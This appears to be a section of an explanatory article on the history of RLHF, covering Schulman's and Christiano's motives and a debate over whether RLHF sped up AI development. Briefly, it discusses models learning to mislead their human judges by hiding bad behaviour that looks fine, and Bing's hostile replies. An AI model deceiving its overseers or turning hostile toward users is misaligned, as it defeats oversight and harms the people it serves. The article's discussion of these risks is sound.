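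| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Many signals, including users' ratings | Reinforcement learning, type not given | Not stated |

The last of these disclosures to name PPO dates from 2023. GRPO and GSPO, two later methods, both use a version of PPO's central formula, the clipped objective. Developers still train models with learned preferences, but they now also use automatic checks, and the judge may be another model.

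### How participants judge the history

Schulman began working on human feedback because he wanted language models to be useful. In his TalkRL interview, he said that GPT-3 had amazed him, but that it was trained only to imitate text, so a better objective could improve it a lot. He was also frustrated by how little information the method uses from each judgement. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, a rater might spend half an hour on one comparison, but training used only the final choice. Adding the raters' separate scores for coherence and accuracy hardly helped. Schulman said the approach "seems kind of dumb" but had so far been hard to beat.

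Christiano's motive was safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he writes that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problem of what to do when people can't judge the output well. He wanted to get the simple version working so that others would start on the harder problem. He had considered using only a synthetic judge in the 2017 experiments, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

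His account also helps explain the two-year gap before the first language model. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

One objection Christiano considers is that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, and some bad behaviour looks fine. He replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its judges. Another objection is that the approach will fail with very capable systems. He grants that this would be a powerful argument if true, but thinks the question is open. He also rejects the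 idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on safety.

The sharpest dispute was over whether RLHF had sped up AI development by making it more profitable. Christiano argued that imitation works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, it reached the public directly, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

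Other commenters pointed to two models OpenAI had released that bear on this question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, with PPO and a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. One user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. But the two models may have had different training data, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of the training method. The InstructGPT experiment, in which raters clearly preferred the PPO model to one trained only with supervised learning, is better evidence, though it can't show whether the public would have ignored a slightly worse chatbot.

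The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023, as an example of a product without RLHF. This was an outsider's guess about Bing's training. If correct, the example would be informative because it concerns how a model responds to provocation rather than its average performance.

Christiano and the critic ended up closer on the size of the effect than their first exchange suggested. The critic put ChatGPT's effect on investment at about 10 billion dollars. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that the critic was comparing it with a total of 200 to 500 billion dollars for 2023, and then he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. Another commenter thought the total was inflated. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.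 In a footnote added later, Christiano offered what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought it forward by perhaps a few days.
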